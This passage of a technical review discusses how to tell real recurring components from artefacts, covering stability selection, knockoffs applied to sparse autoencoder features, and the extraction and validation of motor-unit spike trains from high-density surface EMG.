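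Hofner and colleagues argue that little is lost, because it is difficult to think of a variable as noise if it is so strongly correlated with real ones that the selector picks it more often than average. That is reasonable when the aim is prediction, but it does not help establish whether a recurring component is real. The variables left out of the count are the ones that recur without being causes, like the third variable in the lasso example.

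Shah and Samworth tighten the limit further with two assumptions about variables with a low selection probability. The first is that the share of splits in which such a variable is selected in both halves has a distribution with a single peak. The second, r-concavity, is stronger and also restricts how the distribution falls away from the peak.

Hofner and colleagues illustrate the gain with a study of cell metabolism in autism, with 57 candidate terms, q = 10 and a target of at most one false selection. The original formula cannot meet this target, since even a threshold of 100 per cent gives a limit of 1.75. The single-peak assumption allows a threshold of 87 per cent, and r-concavity allows 69 per cent. In their simulations, the number of false selections exceeded the limit in 1.2 per cent of settings under the single-peak assumption and in 4.0 per cent under r-concavity.

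Stability selection is often conservative. In *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated data with 200 samples and 1000 variables, 20 of which were real. Stability selection usually made no false selections, but it found few of the real variables. The cross-validated lasso found about 14 of the real variables but also selected more than 50 false ones.

Their alternative, integrated path stability selection (IPSS), averages each variable's share over a range of penalties instead of taking the highest. Before averaging, one version converts each share x into (2x − 1)³, or into zero if x is below one half. A variable with a high share at many penalties scores higher than one with a high share at only a few. On measurements of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, with a target of half a false selection, the original method selected one gene, the single-peak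 version two, the r-concave version seven and this version of IPSS sixteen. Nobody knows which genes are the right ones to select in these data, but in most of the simulations IPSS found more real variables and came closer to its target for false ones.

The table gives the limits for the earlier example (p = 1000, q = 20), calculated for one penalty and 50 splits:

| Method | Limit at a share of 0.9 | Limit at a share of 0.6 | Main condition |
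|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2 | Noise variables are exchangeable |
| Complementary pairs, single peak | 0.17 | 1.05 | Only variables with a low selection probability count |
| IPSS, cubed version | 0.0003 | 0.02 | Noise variables rarely pass several splits together |

The IPSS limit at a share of 0.9 is more than a thousand times lower than the original, mostly because of the condition in the last column. Under this condition, the probability that the selector picks a noise variable in both halves of three separate splits is at most (q/p)⁶, as if the six halves were independent data sets. But every split reuses the same samples, so a noise variable that looks good by luck in one split tends to look good in the next. A noise variable with a selection probability of exactly q/p would therefore normally violate the condition, although one with a probability well below q/p can satisfy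 it. Melikechi and Miller examine the condition in simulations, but an analyst with real data cannot check it directly.

### The plain split-sample test

In the simplest version, the analyst splits the data once, runs the selector on each half, and keeps only what it selects from both halves. Under the original two assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most q²/p, which is 0.4 in the example.

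Splitting the sample reduces power, because each half contains only half the evidence. Suppose a real effect lies three standard errors from zero in the full data, and the selector accepts anything above two. In each half the effect lies only 2.1 standard errors from zero, so it passes in a given half 55 per cent of the time and in both halves 30 per cent of the time. A noise variable passes in both about one time in 2,000. A single test on the full data with the same false alarm rate would find the effect 39 per cent of the time, so splitting loses about a quarter of the discoveries that test would make.

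Splitting the data does the most harm when the data set is small. Hofner and colleagues found that stability selection recovered very few real variables from 50 samples, because each run used only 25 of them. The result of a single split also depends on luck. The effect in the example, with a 30 per cent chance of passing, could easily pass one split and fail the next. Stability selection removes most of this arbitrariness by averaging over many splits.

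To gain power, an analyst might give each run more than half of the data. The runs then share samples, and any accident in the shared samples repeats. Take a noise variable that has just passed the threshold of two standard errors in one subsample. The chance that it also passes in another depends on the overlap:

| How the two subsamples relate | Chance that the noise variable passes again |
|---|---|
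| No samples in common | 2% |
| Two halves drawn independently, which share about half of their samples | 18% |
| Two subsamples of 90 per cent, which share about 90 per cent of their samples | 59% |

Agreement between heavily overlapping subsamples is therefore weak evidence. The random halves in stability selection also overlap from one draw to the next, but this doesn't invalidate the proof, which relies only on comparing each half with its complement. That reliance also restricts the size of the subsamples. Hofner and colleagues point out that larger ones would need a different limit.

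Two halves of a dataset can share information even when they have no samples in common. *Stability selection* and its successors assume that the samples are independent, but neighbouring moments in an EMG are not. If an analyst assigns single moments to the two halves at random, parts of the same action potential will land in both. Long, separate stretches of the recording make a better split. For language models, the natural unit is the whole document, since fragments of one text share a subject and style.

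Preparing the data can also leak information between the halves of a split. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), a variant that adds random noise to the variables, proves its limit assuming that the selector uses only its own half of the data and that any settings are fixed or computed from that half. Whitening an EMG with correlations from the whole recording violates this assumption, as does choosing the size of an SAE dictionary by its performance on all the texts.

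### Components have no fixed list of candidates

In the vitamin study, the list of 4,088 candidates existed before anyone ran the lasso, so selection only meant accepting or rejecting each one. In contrast, each run of a decomposition creates its own candidates.

This leaves p and q without a clear meaning. For an SAE with 16,384 features, if the candidates are the features themselves, every run "selects" all of them, so q equals p and the limit at π = 0.9 is 20,480 false features, more than the dictionary contains. If the candidates are instead all the directions that a feature could have taken, p is practically infinite and the limit falls to almost zero, which would imply that nearly every recurring feature is real. That conclusion relies on exchangeability, meaning that the algorithm is equally likely to return any wrong direction. This assumption failed badly in the earlier example,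 where PCA returned the same two wrong directions from every half.

Researchers can partly fix this problem by training one SAE on some of the data and freezing its list of features. They then repeatedly split the remaining data into complementary halves and train a new SAE on each half. A frozen feature counts as selected if the new SAE contains a match. The two SAEs in a pair must start from different seeds, because a shared seed could by itself make them agree. The list is now fixed relative to the data used to test it, and Shah and Samworth's theorem applies because it makes no assumption about the selector.

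The resulting limit is weak, however. If 30 per cent of the frozen features find a match in an average run, about the share that Paulo and Belrose reported between seeds, then q is about 4,900 and q/p is 0.3, compared with 0.02 in the regression example. At π = 0.9, as many as 1,800 features with a below-average chance of a match could pass. More importantly, the theorem would limit only the number of features that seem more repeatable than they are, not the number that are repeatable but false.

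The selection share therefore loses its guarantee about false discoveries, but it still ranks components by how reliably they recur. Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance probability for SAE features is a share of this kind, computed over seeds instead of halves. Such a ranking helps decide which components to examine first and which to distrust. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the method's success depends on the quality of its ranking, even for ordinary variables.

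Near-duplicate variables can distort the ranking. If two variables are almost identical and the selector picks one or the other by chance, each is selected in about 50 per cent of the subsamples. Both then fall below a threshold of π = 0.6, even though one of the two is selected every time. As a remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often at least one member of a related group is selected. For learned components, this requires deciding which ones belong together, which brings back the matching problem.

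Researchers also can no longer take the cut-off from the formula. They can instead run the whole procedure on shuffled data and see what shares arise without structure, much as Meinshausen and Bühlmann did with the 160 genes. This guards against random accidents but not against systematic artefacts, which survive resampling because they are in every part of the data. Computing time is a further obstacle. In 2010, stability selection with 100 half-samples took about ten seconds for a lasso with 1000 variables and 100 samples, whereas 100 half-samples for a language model mean training 100 SAEs.

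### Knockoffs and a sentiment label

If a trained SAE is never refit, its features form a fixed list. Researchers can then apply selection methods with error control to that list if they have an outcome to predict. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, a method that uses neither half-samples nor reruns.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other variables as the originals do, but the computer generates them without using the outcome. They therefore show how well a variable of this kind would predict the outcome by luck. The analyst fits one model to the originals and the copies together and computes, for each variable j,

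W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j is the coefficient of the original and β̃_j that of its copy. If the original adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with W below −t is therefore an estimate of the number of noise variables with W above t. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ the target

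This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections among all selections. Stability selection limits their expected number instead.

Enkhbayar used an existing SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. To make the calculation feasible, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activity, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these features and their knockoffs.

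At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 features, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula above implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower. If the guarantee holds, about 13 of the 129 selections are false on average. The guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions, so a single list can contain a higher proportion of false positives, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false positives.

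The guarantee also may not hold exactly, because it requires copies that match the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features were Gaussian, but SAE features are often exactly zero. The third-ranked feature, for example, was active on only 5 per cent of inputs, which a Gaussian copy cannot reproduce. *Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) extends IPSS to any measure of a variable's importance, including scores from decision trees, without requiring this joint distribution. The method would suit a frozen SAE dictionary, but it again requires IPSS's conditions on noise variables.

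Enkhbayar's interpretation of the result is a larger problem. The method tests whether a feature helps to predict the sentiment label once the other features are known, but Enkhbayar describes the 129 selected features as genuine and the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations. A feature that tracks French text or chemical names could be important to the model's computation and still fail the test, because it is unrelated to whether a reviewer liked a film. Enkhbayar also treats strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading features, but noise alone produces negative values, and the method relies on them to set its threshold. Enkhbayar does acknowledge that association with a label does not establish causal importance. The study used one SAE and one random seed, so it did not test whether the selected features recur.

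A feature can also pass the test without being a distinct source. In the two-electrode example, if the label depends only on the source with the pattern (2, 1), one component of the correct decomposition predicts the label and the other adds nothing. In the sum-and-difference decomposition, that source's activity equals one third of the sum component plus the difference component. Both components then help to predict the label, and with enough data a knockoff test would select both, although neither is a source.

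## How motor units are extracted from muscle recordings and screened

Stability selection and knockoffs both need a fixed list of candidates, which a muscle recording doesn't provide. The usual motor-unit algorithm builds the list by searching for one spike train at a time, restarting many times. It deletes duplicates and discards trains that score badly on a few simple measures.

The recording is usually high-density surface EMG, made with a grid of electrodes (often 64) a few millimetres apart on the skin. The participant normally pushes against a fixed support (an isometric contraction) so that the muscle hardly moves and each motor unit's action potential keeps roughly the same shape.

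### Recovering one spike train

Negro and colleagues published a widely used version of the algorithm in 2016. Like its successors, it must first undo the spread of each action potential over time. If a spike produces the readings 1, 0.5 and 0 at one electrode, subtracting half of the previous reading from each reading gives 1, 0 and −0.25, which is closer to a single sharp spike. Also adding a quarter of the reading two steps back removes the −0.25 and leaves 0.125 one step later. A weighted sum of present and past readings can therefore recover the moment of firing.

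The algorithm makes past readings available by adding delayed copies of every channel to the data, a step called extension. In the notation of Klotz and Rohlén, R delays turn M channels into M(R + 1) rows of data and each motor unit into L + R sources, one for each possible delay, where L is the length of the action potential in samples. Each additional delay adds M rows and N sources, where N is the number of active motor units. With 64 electrodes, 10 motor units and action potentials of 100 samples, the rows outnumber the sources from 18 delays onwards. But one of Klotz and Rohlén's simulations had 132 active motor units under 64 electrodes, so each delay added more sources than rows, and the rows could never outnumber the sources. In that case, the algorithm can recover only some of the motor units and has to treat the others as noise.

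The next step, as in other forms of ICA, is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. If the sources are roughly uncorrelated, whitening makes their patterns roughly perpendicular, so a motor unit's whitened pattern is a good filter for that unit. Whitening also amplifies the weakest directions, which contain mostly noise. Klotz and Rohlén limit this by adding a small constant to the variance of every direction before rescaling.

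The algorithm then looks for a filter w, a list of weights of total length one, whose output y(t) = w·z(t) is mostly near zero with a few tall peaks. Here z(t) is the whitened data at time t. Negro and colleagues' version maximizes an approximation of skewness, the average of y³, which is high for such an output. With this objective, each step of the standard fixed-point search (FastICA) reduces to

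w_new ∝ Σ_t y(t)² z(t)

followed by rescaling w to length one. The new filter is an average of the data that gives most weight to the moments when the old filter had a large output. Suppose the old filter responds to motor unit A with peaks of 3 and to motor unit B with peaks of 2. If the two fire equally often and their patterns are perpendicular and equally long, the new filter combines them in the ratio 9 to 4. The advantage of A grows from 1.5 to 2.25, then to 5.1 and then to 26. Three steps turn a filter that responded to both motor units into one that responds almost only to A.

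To get firing times, the algorithm usually squares the output, finds the peaks and sorts them by height into two groups with k-means clustering. It labels the taller peaks as spikes and the shorter ones as noise or other motor units. Many versions then refine the result by averaging the whitened data at the detected spikes, using that average as a new filter and detecting the spikes again.

The search can also settle on something other than a single motor unit. Klotz and Rohlén show that the objective can increase when a filter also responds to a second motor unit, so a blend of two units can be a maximum. Outliers also increase the objective, and a typical false solution is a "spike train" with only one spike.

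Raising the power in the objective reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If the true spikes have height 1 and a neighbour's have height 0.5, squaring gives 1 and 0.25, while the fifth power gives 1 and 0.03. But with the fifth power, an outlier of height 1.5 counts as much as 7.6 ordinary spikes, compared with 2.25 for the square. No single power suits every motor unit in a recording. In three of Klotz and Rohlén's examples, the best powers were 1.91, 3.12 and 5.53. The lowest was for spikes that varied in height but were much taller than the neighbour's, and the highest was for spikes of steady height that were only slightly taller than the neighbour's.

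### Why the search keeps finding the same motor unit

With action potentials of 100 samples and 16 delays, each motor unit appears in the extended data as 116 sources, which are copies of the same spike train shifted by one sample at a time. Many of these copies are too weak for the search to find, but several are usually strong enough, so searches from two different starting points can return the same motor unit with its spike trains offset by a few milliseconds.

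Starts also converge on large motor units more often than on small ones, because the action potentials of large units dominate the recording. A filter that at first responds slightly more strongly to one large unit soon responds to little else. If each start has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a particular small motor unit, 100 starts will miss it 37 per cent of the time.

If 40 of 100 starts end at the same spike train, that is weak evidence that the train belongs to one motor neuron. The 40 searches differed only in their seed and used the same voltages, noise and whitening, so the count just measures how many starting points lead to that solution. Many starts can lead to a strong motor unit, but they can also lead to a blend of two strong motor units with similar action potentials.

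Algorithms therefore treat repeated convergence as a nuisance, and there are several ways to deal with it:

- **Comparing spike trains.** The program deletes one of two trains if they largely coincide at some delay.
- **Deflation.** The program forces each new filter to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. This prevents exact repeats, but not delayed copies. A spike train is almost uncorrelated with a shifted version of itself, so after whitening their patterns are roughly perpendicular anyway.
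- **Peel-off.** The program estimates the motor unit's action potential at every electrode and subtracts it from the recording at each firing time. Smaller motor units then become easier to find. If the program has detected a spike that never happened, however, it subtracts a waveform that was not there and adds an error to the remaining data.

Peel-off subtracts a motor unit's estimated signal from the recording once the unit has been found, so later starts have little of that unit left to find. The number of times the unit is found would then depend more on the program than on the muscle.

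### Screening scores

Researchers screen the remaining spike trains with scores that need no ground truth. The most common is the silhouette (SIL), which compares the heights of the peaks labeled as spikes with those labeled as noise. Klotz and Rohlén write it as

SIL = (μ_p − μ_n)² / (σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_n)²)

where μ_p and μ_n are the average heights of the spike peaks and the noise peaks, and σ_p is the standard deviation of the spike peaks. A silhouette of 0.9, a common cut-off, means that the two averages are three standard deviations apart. At 0.85, another common choice, they are about 2.4 apart.

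The pulse-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the strength of the output at the spikes with its strength at all other times, in decibels:

PNR = 10 log₁₀(E[φ² at the spikes] / E[φ² at all other times])

Here φ is the output after squaring, so a PNR of 30 means the average φ² is a thousand times larger at the spikes than elsewhere.

The third score uses only the firing times. In a steady contraction, a motor neuron fires at fairly regular intervals, so researchers compute the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. If the intervals average 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, the coefficient is 0.15.

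These scores can disagree widely. Suppose a 30-second output contains 300 peaks of height 1 from the target motor unit, 300 of height 0.5 from a neighbour and 2,700 noise peaks of height 0.1. K-means splits the peaks into two groups to minimize the sum of their squared distances from their group's average. That sum is 37.5 if the neighbour's peaks join the target's and 43.2 if they join the noise, so the best split puts them with the target's. The neighbour's peaks are slightly closer in height to the noise peaks, but there are so many noise peaks that the average of a shared group would be only 0.14. The resulting train has 600 spikes, half of them from another motor neuron.

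| | Correct train (300 spikes) | Merged train (600 spikes) |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Pulse-to-noise ratio | 27.8 dB | 31.5 dB |
| Coefficient of variation, if the two fire independently at 10 per second | 0.15 | about 0.58 |
| Rate of agreement with the target's true spikes | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The merged train has a lower silhouette than the correct train but still passes a cut-off of 0.85. Its pulse-to-noise ratio is higher, because counting the neighbour's peaks as spikes removes them from the noise and lowers the noise estimate. Only the irregular intervals clearly show the merger. If the neighbour's peaks had been as tall as the target's, the silhouette would have been perfect.

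A limit on the coefficient of variation can accept inaccurate spike trains and artefacts, and can reject real motor units. If the algorithm misses one spike in ten at random, the coefficient of a train that starts at 0.15 rises to about 0.35, which some studies still allow. Artefacts can also be very regular. Mains interference at 50 cycles a second has a coefficient near zero, so a limit on the firing rate has to exclude it. A real motor neuron can fire irregularly, for example when the force changes quickly, and a strict limit on the coefficient would remove it.

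Klotz and Rohlén found in simulations that the silhouette was better than the pulse-to-noise ratio, but both had limited sensitivity to false and missed spikes. The silhouette doesn't account for how much the heights of the noise peaks vary, so it may not reflect a few tall ones among many small ones. It also falls to zero for a perfect output with no background peaks, because k-means then divides the true spikes into two groups with the same average height.

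Both scores were also highly correlated with the objective that the search maximizes, as expected, because all of them reward tall peaks above a quiet background. A high silhouette therefore confirms that the search found the kind of output its objective favors, but is less informative about whether that output is one motor neuron.

### Screening by eye

Researchers usually inspect the surviving trains as well, and in some muscles they reject most of them. The paper that introduced *I-Spin live*, an open-source program for detecting motor unit spikes during a contraction, reports how many motor units an automatic decomposition found in four leg muscles and how many an operator kept. The contractions were at 20 and 40 per cent of the participant's maximum force, and the numbers are averages per participant:

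| Muscle | Found at 20% | Kept at 20% | Found at 40% | Kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vastus lateralis (outer thigh) | 20 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Vastus medialis (inner thigh) | 14 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Gastrocnemius lateralis (outer calf) | 25 | 4 | 29 | 5 |
| Gastrocnemius medialis (inner calf) | 19 | 13 | 13 | 4 |

The algorithm returned the most components in the outer calf, but the operator rejected more than 80 per cent of them, so the number of motor units found is a poor measure of success. In the tibialis anterior, a shin muscle researchers often use for this work, the operator removed only one of about 15 components.

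The operator removed trains whose spikes were not clearly separated from the noise, and the silhouette largely measures this same separation. In the next step, manual editing, an editor deletes apparent false spikes, adds apparent missed ones and recomputes the filter. This generally improves the trains, but an editor who expects regular firing may add a spike in a long gap and delete one that comes early. The edited train will then look more regular even if the motor neuron fired irregularly.

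### Adapting the search to each motor unit

*Unlocking the Full Potential of High-Density Surface EMG* (Grison, Mendez Guerra and colleagues, 2024) uses swarm-contrastive decomposition to find motor units that a fixed objective misses. For each motor unit, the method tries several powers in the objective. It keeps the candidate with the most regular firing, moves the powers towards the one that produced it and restarts the filters from the average of the data at its spikes. After ten such updates, it accepts the spike train if its silhouette exceeds 0.85 and it is not a duplicate. It then subtracts the motor unit from the recording and looks for the next one. A final screen removes trains with a coefficient of variation above 0.35 or a firing rate outside 2 to 35 per second.

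Grison and colleagues compared this method with Negro and colleagues' algorithm on simulated forearm recordings with a pool of 100 motor neurons, at ten levels of muscle activation and five levels of noise. They also compared the two on experimental recordings, some of which included simultaneous recordings from electrodes inside the muscle. They report that this method found more motor units and more accurate firing times throughout, with more than three times as many units in certain experimental conditions.

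The improvement in accuracy matters more than the larger number of components, because a looser screen would also have produced more. One weakness is that the method uses regularity twice, first to choose among candidates and then to screen them. When a program picks the most regular of many candidates, that candidate's regularity is no longer independent evidence that it is real. The tests against simulated spike trains and intramuscular recordings do not have this problem.

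### Accuracy when the true spikes are known

In a simulation, researchers know every true spike, so they can check the decomposition directly. I-Spin live tested its algorithm on a simulated cylindrical muscle with 150 motor units, recorded by 65 surface electrodes and by an intramuscular array. The algorithm found about 10 motor units from the surface recordings and 12 from the intramuscular ones. Their average rate of agreement with the true spike trains was 99.2 per cent for surface recordings and 100 per cent for intramuscular recordings.

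These results describe only the spike trains that passed a silhouette cut-off and manual editing, in a simulated muscle much simpler than a real one. Within those limits, they show that a component that passes can be an almost perfect copy of one neuron's output, but also that the method finds few of the neurons. In *Scalable Biophysical Simulations of the Neuromuscular System* (2021), a different algorithm recovered only four of the 20 motor units in a simulated biceps. The software also discarded four of the 65 channels as faulty, although the simulation contained no faulty channels.

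Until recently, researchers mostly tested their algorithms on private data and with different measures, so their accuracy figures were hard to compare. *MUniverse* (Mamidanna, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) presents an open benchmark with fully simulated recordings, hybrids of simulated and real data with known spikes, and ordinary experimental recordings. Its software can run several methods on the same data, including swarm-contrastive decomposition and an autoencoder-based algorithm. It reports silhouettes next to comparisons with the true spikes, so researchers can check how often a spike train with a high silhouette is wrong.

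The software also estimates an upper bound on performance. Klotz and Rohlén use a related idea in their simulations, where they build each filter from the true action potentials instead of searching for it. Comparing this filter with the ordinary algorithm helps explain why a motor unit was missed, which a low yield alone does not show. If even the filter built from the true action potentials cannot isolate the unit, the recording does not contain enough information for a linear filter of this kind. If it can, the algorithm's search failed to find a filter that works.

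A public competition, MUnitQuest, is extending the benchmark. Teams submit spike trains for two separate tasks, one with isometric contractions and one with dynamic contractions, in which the action potentials change shape as the muscle moves. For practice, the organizers released 100 experimental and simulated isometric recordings (Klotz, Mamidanna and colleagues, *MUnitQuest Familiarization Data for the Isometric Challenge*, 2026) and 100 simulated dynamic ones. The current leaderboard is preliminary. The final round, in which teams do not see the true labels, opens on 1 November 2026, and the organizers will announce the winners on 15 January 2027 (University of Stuttgart, *Launching MUnitQuest*, 2026).

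The organizers also asked other groups to contribute labeled recordings, and experts review each one. Reliable labels are harder to get for experimental data. If the labels came from running an existing algorithm on the same surface recording, a new algorithm would score well by making the same mistakes.

### Reusing a filter on new data

Repetition is much better evidence that a component is real when it occurs in new data. A researcher can learn a filter on one contraction and apply it unchanged to another. If the filter only fitted noise or a single outlier in the first recording, it should not produce a clean, regular spike train in the second.

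I-Spin live works this way, because it has to detect spikes while the participant is still contracting the muscle. Its developers learned filters on a simulated contraction at 20 per cent of maximum force and applied them to three others. The table gives the average rate of agreement with the true spikes:

| New contraction | Surface electrodes | Electrodes in the muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Force varying between 15 and 25% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
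| Steady at 10% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Steady at 30% | 88.6% | 80.3% |

The filters worked almost perfectly at 10 per cent, but only three of the ten motor units found from the surface were active at that force. The other seven were silent because the muscle recruits more motor units as the force rises. A rule that rejected every component missing from the second contraction would therefore have rejected seven real motor units.

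At 30 per cent, the decline was uneven. In the developers' example, a filter for one motor unit had also begun to respond to another, and the merged train contained many false spikes. A filter only has to separate its target from the motor units that are active while the algorithm learns it. If a stronger contraction recruits a motor unit with a similar action potential, the filter may not separate the two. Testing at a higher force can therefore reveal a weakness that retesting at the original force would not. But if both motor units had been active from the beginning, the algorithm could have learned a filter that responded to both, and the merged train would have appeared in every contraction that used both.

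### Following a motor unit across sessions

To find out whether training or disease changes a motor neuron, researchers have to identify the same neuron again days or weeks later. They can compare the shape of its action potential across the electrodes, or apply the filter that extracted it from the first recording to the new one. They cannot compare firing times, because the neuron does not fire at the same times in each session.

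Both methods depend on the waveform staying the same. If the grid is put back on the skin a few millimetres from its old position, it records different waveforms from the same motor units, so a real motor unit may fail to match. Different motor units may also be matched by mistake, because neighbouring units can have almost identical waveforms, as in the simulations by Klotz and colleagues. The margin over the second-best candidate therefore matters as much as the similarity itself. For example, a best match of 0.95 is convincing if the second-best is 0.60, but not if it is 0.94.

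A good match across sessions is stronger evidence than many matches within one recording, because the noise, the firing times and the electrode position have all changed. It makes a random artefact very unlikely. It does less to exclude a merged pair, because two motor units that lie close together in one session will still lie close together in the next.

### Combining several decompositions of one signal

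Repeating a decomposition can also help correct a spike train whose source is not in doubt. In 2014, Kline and De Luca proposed an algorithm that combines several decompositions of the same surface EMG signal to reduce small errors in spike timing and the number of missed or false spikes.

This works best when the decompositions make different mistakes. If five decompositions each independently miss a given spike 5 per cent of the time, a majority vote misses it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Similarly, if each estimate of the spike's timing has an independent error of one millisecond, averaging five estimates reduces the error to about 0.45 milliseconds.

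But all five decompositions use the same signal, so when a large action potential from another motor unit covers a small one, all five may miss the same spike. If that happens to 3 per cent of the spikes, the vote will miss at least 3 per cent, however many decompositions the researcher adds. Comparing the five trains won't reveal the missing spikes, because they are missing from all five. The researcher can find them only by recording them with another method.

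## Checking repeatable muscle components against a second recording

Researchers can find the mistakes that all decompositions of a surface EMG share by recording inside the muscle with a needle, fine wires or a thin strip of electrodes while the grid records on the skin. The two recordings pick up some of the same motor units, but with different waveforms and noise. If separate decompositions of the two recordings return the same firing times, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because unrelated spike trains share only a few spikes.

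### Two-source validation

Researchers call this comparison two-source validation. *Control of motor unit firing during step-like increases in voluntary force* describes a test in which the experimenters decomposed the surface and intramuscular signals independently, with separate algorithms. They found 119 motor units in both signals, and the surface decomposition was 95 per cent accurate on average for these units. *The control and training of single motor units in isometric tasks* gives an example from a contraction in which the force rose, held steady and fell. One motor unit appeared in both recordings, with a rate of agreement above 94 per cent and no errors in its first or last discharges.

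The reference comes from decomposing the intramuscular recording, so it can also be wrong. Researchers trust it more because electrodes among the muscle fibres pick up fewer motor units, with sharper action potentials. Some also check it, as in *Blind identification of the spinal cord output in humans*, where one expert decomposed the intramuscular signals by hand and another independently used an automatic method.

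The measured agreement depends on the rule for deciding whether two spike trains come from the same motor unit. *Caution Is Necessary for Acceptance of Motor Units With Intermediate Matching* (Chen and Zhou, 2022) compares several such rules. An earlier test by Chen's group required a matching rate of at least 80 per cent, where the matching rate is twice the number of common spikes divided by the total in both trains. Other groups required only 30 or 50 per cent of each train's spikes to coincide, which corresponds to a rate of agreement of 0.18 or 0.33.

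Suppose ten pairs of spike trains come from the same ten motor units. Six pairs have a rate of agreement of 0.95, and the other four have 0.45 because the surface decomposition made many errors. The strict rule finds six common motor units with an average agreement of 0.95. The lenient rule finds all ten, with an average of 0.75. A high average may therefore just mean that the rule excluded the bad decompositions.

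Chen and Zhou argue that a pair with moderate agreement most likely comes from one motor unit that the algorithm has decomposed badly, since random pairs usually have a matching rate below 20 per cent. For ordinary experiments, which have no second recording, they suggest decomposing the same surface signal repeatedly and independently, and distrusting trains that agree only partly from run to run. Partial agreement shows that at least one of the trains contains errors, but full agreement does not rule errors out, because both trains may contain the same ones.

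### Motor units that the test cannot check

The 119 common motor units made up only 10.4 per cent of the 1,143 in the study. The comparison neither confirmed nor refuted the other 1,024.

Yeung, Negro and Vujaklija (2024) show in *Adaptive HD-sEMG decomposition* why so many components can remain unchecked. They inserted pairs of fine wires into a wrist muscle and placed a 64-electrode grid on the skin above. For each spike train from the surface recording, they averaged the intramuscular signal around the firing times. The average shows a distinct action potential if the wires pick up the motor unit that produced the spike train, and otherwise is almost flat, less than 2 microvolts high.

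If the average is flat, the motor unit may be real but have no muscle fibres near the wires, or the spike train may be false, with firing times that correspond to nothing in the muscle. Two-source validation can't distinguish between these cases. It also can't check the surface decomposition of deep motor units that only the wires pick up, because there is no surface component to compare.

High forces are also a problem, because so many motor units are active that the intramuscular signal becomes hard to decompose. Yeung and colleagues therefore kept their contractions to between 5 and 15 per cent of maximum force. Within that range, their intramuscular reference confirmed that filters learned in one contraction became less accurate when the force or the wrist angle changed, as simulations had suggested.

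Researchers can check more motor units when they put more electrodes inside the muscle. *The identification of extensive samples of motor units in human muscles* used a strip of 40 intramuscular electrodes and two 64-electrode surface grids. Grison and colleagues tested their swarm-contrastive method against intramuscular arrays in two people. It found an average of 41.6 motor units in one person and 12.0 in the other, compared with 13.7 and 2.1 for the older algorithm. It also found more motor units that matched the intramuscular recordings, so at least some of the extra components were real.

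The 95 per cent accuracy does not necessarily apply to unmatched motor units. To be matched, a motor unit has to produce a strong enough signal at the skin and lie close enough to the electrodes inside the muscle to appear in both recordings, and its surface decomposition has to be good enough to pass the matching rule. The spike trains of unmatched units may well contain more errors.

### Rebuilding the signal and decomposing it again

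Carlo De Luca, Hamid Nawab and their colleagues used a test that covers every motor unit and needs no needle. Its names include "reconstruct-and-test" and "decompose-synthesize-decompose-compare". It has four steps:

1. Decompose the recording into spike trains and action potentials.
2. Build an artificial signal by placing each motor unit's action potential at its firing times, and add white noise as strong as the part of the recording that the decomposition left unexplained.
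3. Decompose the artificial signal.
4. Compare the new spike trains with the ones from step 1.

The method is attractive because the true firing times of the artificial signal are known and the signal is about as crowded as the recording. Many users treat the result as an accuracy score for each motor unit. *Neuromotor control associates with muscle weakness observed with McArdle sign*, a study of multiple sclerosis, included only motor units that scored at least 90 per cent. *Variations in Static Force Control and Motor Unit Behavior* applied the same cut-off and cited average accuracies of 92.5 to 97.6 per cent from earlier work.

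In a 2011 letter, *Surface EMG Decomposition Requires an Appropriate Validation*, Dario Farina and Roger Enoka objected that the test shows consistency, not accuracy. De Luca and Nawab defended the test in a reply.

The objection applies to the earlier example of a merged train, in which half of the 600 spikes came from a neighbouring motor unit. Step 2 gives all 600 spikes the same average action potential, so the artificial signal contains a single source that fires 600 times. The second decomposition can recover that source perfectly, and the merged train then scores 100 per cent. If the algorithm missed a motor unit altogether, Step 2 replaces that unit's action potentials with white noise. White noise looks much less like a spike, so the artificial signal may be easier to decompose than the real one.

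In a variant of the test, researchers randomize the firing times before rebuilding the signal. This makes the test harder because the action potentials overlap in new ways, but their shapes and number still come from the first decomposition. An algorithm that scores low on either version has failed to recover its own output from a signal built to its assumptions, so it is unlikely to do better on a recording from a real muscle.

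Independent researchers also looked for other tests. Hu, Rymer and Suresh (2013), in *Assessment of validity of a high-yield surface electromyogram decomposition*, noted that only the developers had thoroughly examined the reliability of this decomposition system. They averaged the EMG from a hand muscle around each motor unit's firing times, and repeated this after adding random errors to the times. If the original times are right, the errors should blur the average action potential. *Control of motor unit firing during step-like increases in voluntary force* reports that, at forces up to 50 per cent of maximum, signals rebuilt from perturbed decompositions no longer resembled the original EMG.

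This is evidence that the firing times are not arbitrary, but it can't reveal missed firings, as the same paper acknowledges. A merged train can also pass this check if the two motor units have similar action potentials. Noise can produce a sharp average too, if an algorithm selects the moments when the noise happens to resemble a template.

The two sides later agreed that using simulated signals is "more limited than an experimental validation." De Luca, Nawab and Joshua Kline quoted and endorsed that view in another letter, which responded to *The extraction of neural strategies from the surface EMG*, a review of the field by Farina, Merletti and Enoka (2014). De Luca was then president of Delsys, the company that developed the decomposition technology and funded the letter.

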